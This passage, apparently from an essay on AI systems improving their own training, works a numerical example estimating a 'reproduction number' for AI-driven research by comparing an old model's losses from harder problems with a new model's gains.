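Matched projects could also measure hardening if the old model worked on both last year's training procedure and this year's. Suppose the old model achieves 20% less on this year's procedure than on last year's, and the new model achieves 15% more than the old one on the same procedure. If both comparisons cover the same rise in capability, the reproduction number is the new model's gain divided by the loss from hardening, both on a logarithmic scale, which is 0.140/0.223, or about 0.63. The new model would be a better improver, but not by enough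 to make up for the harder problems.
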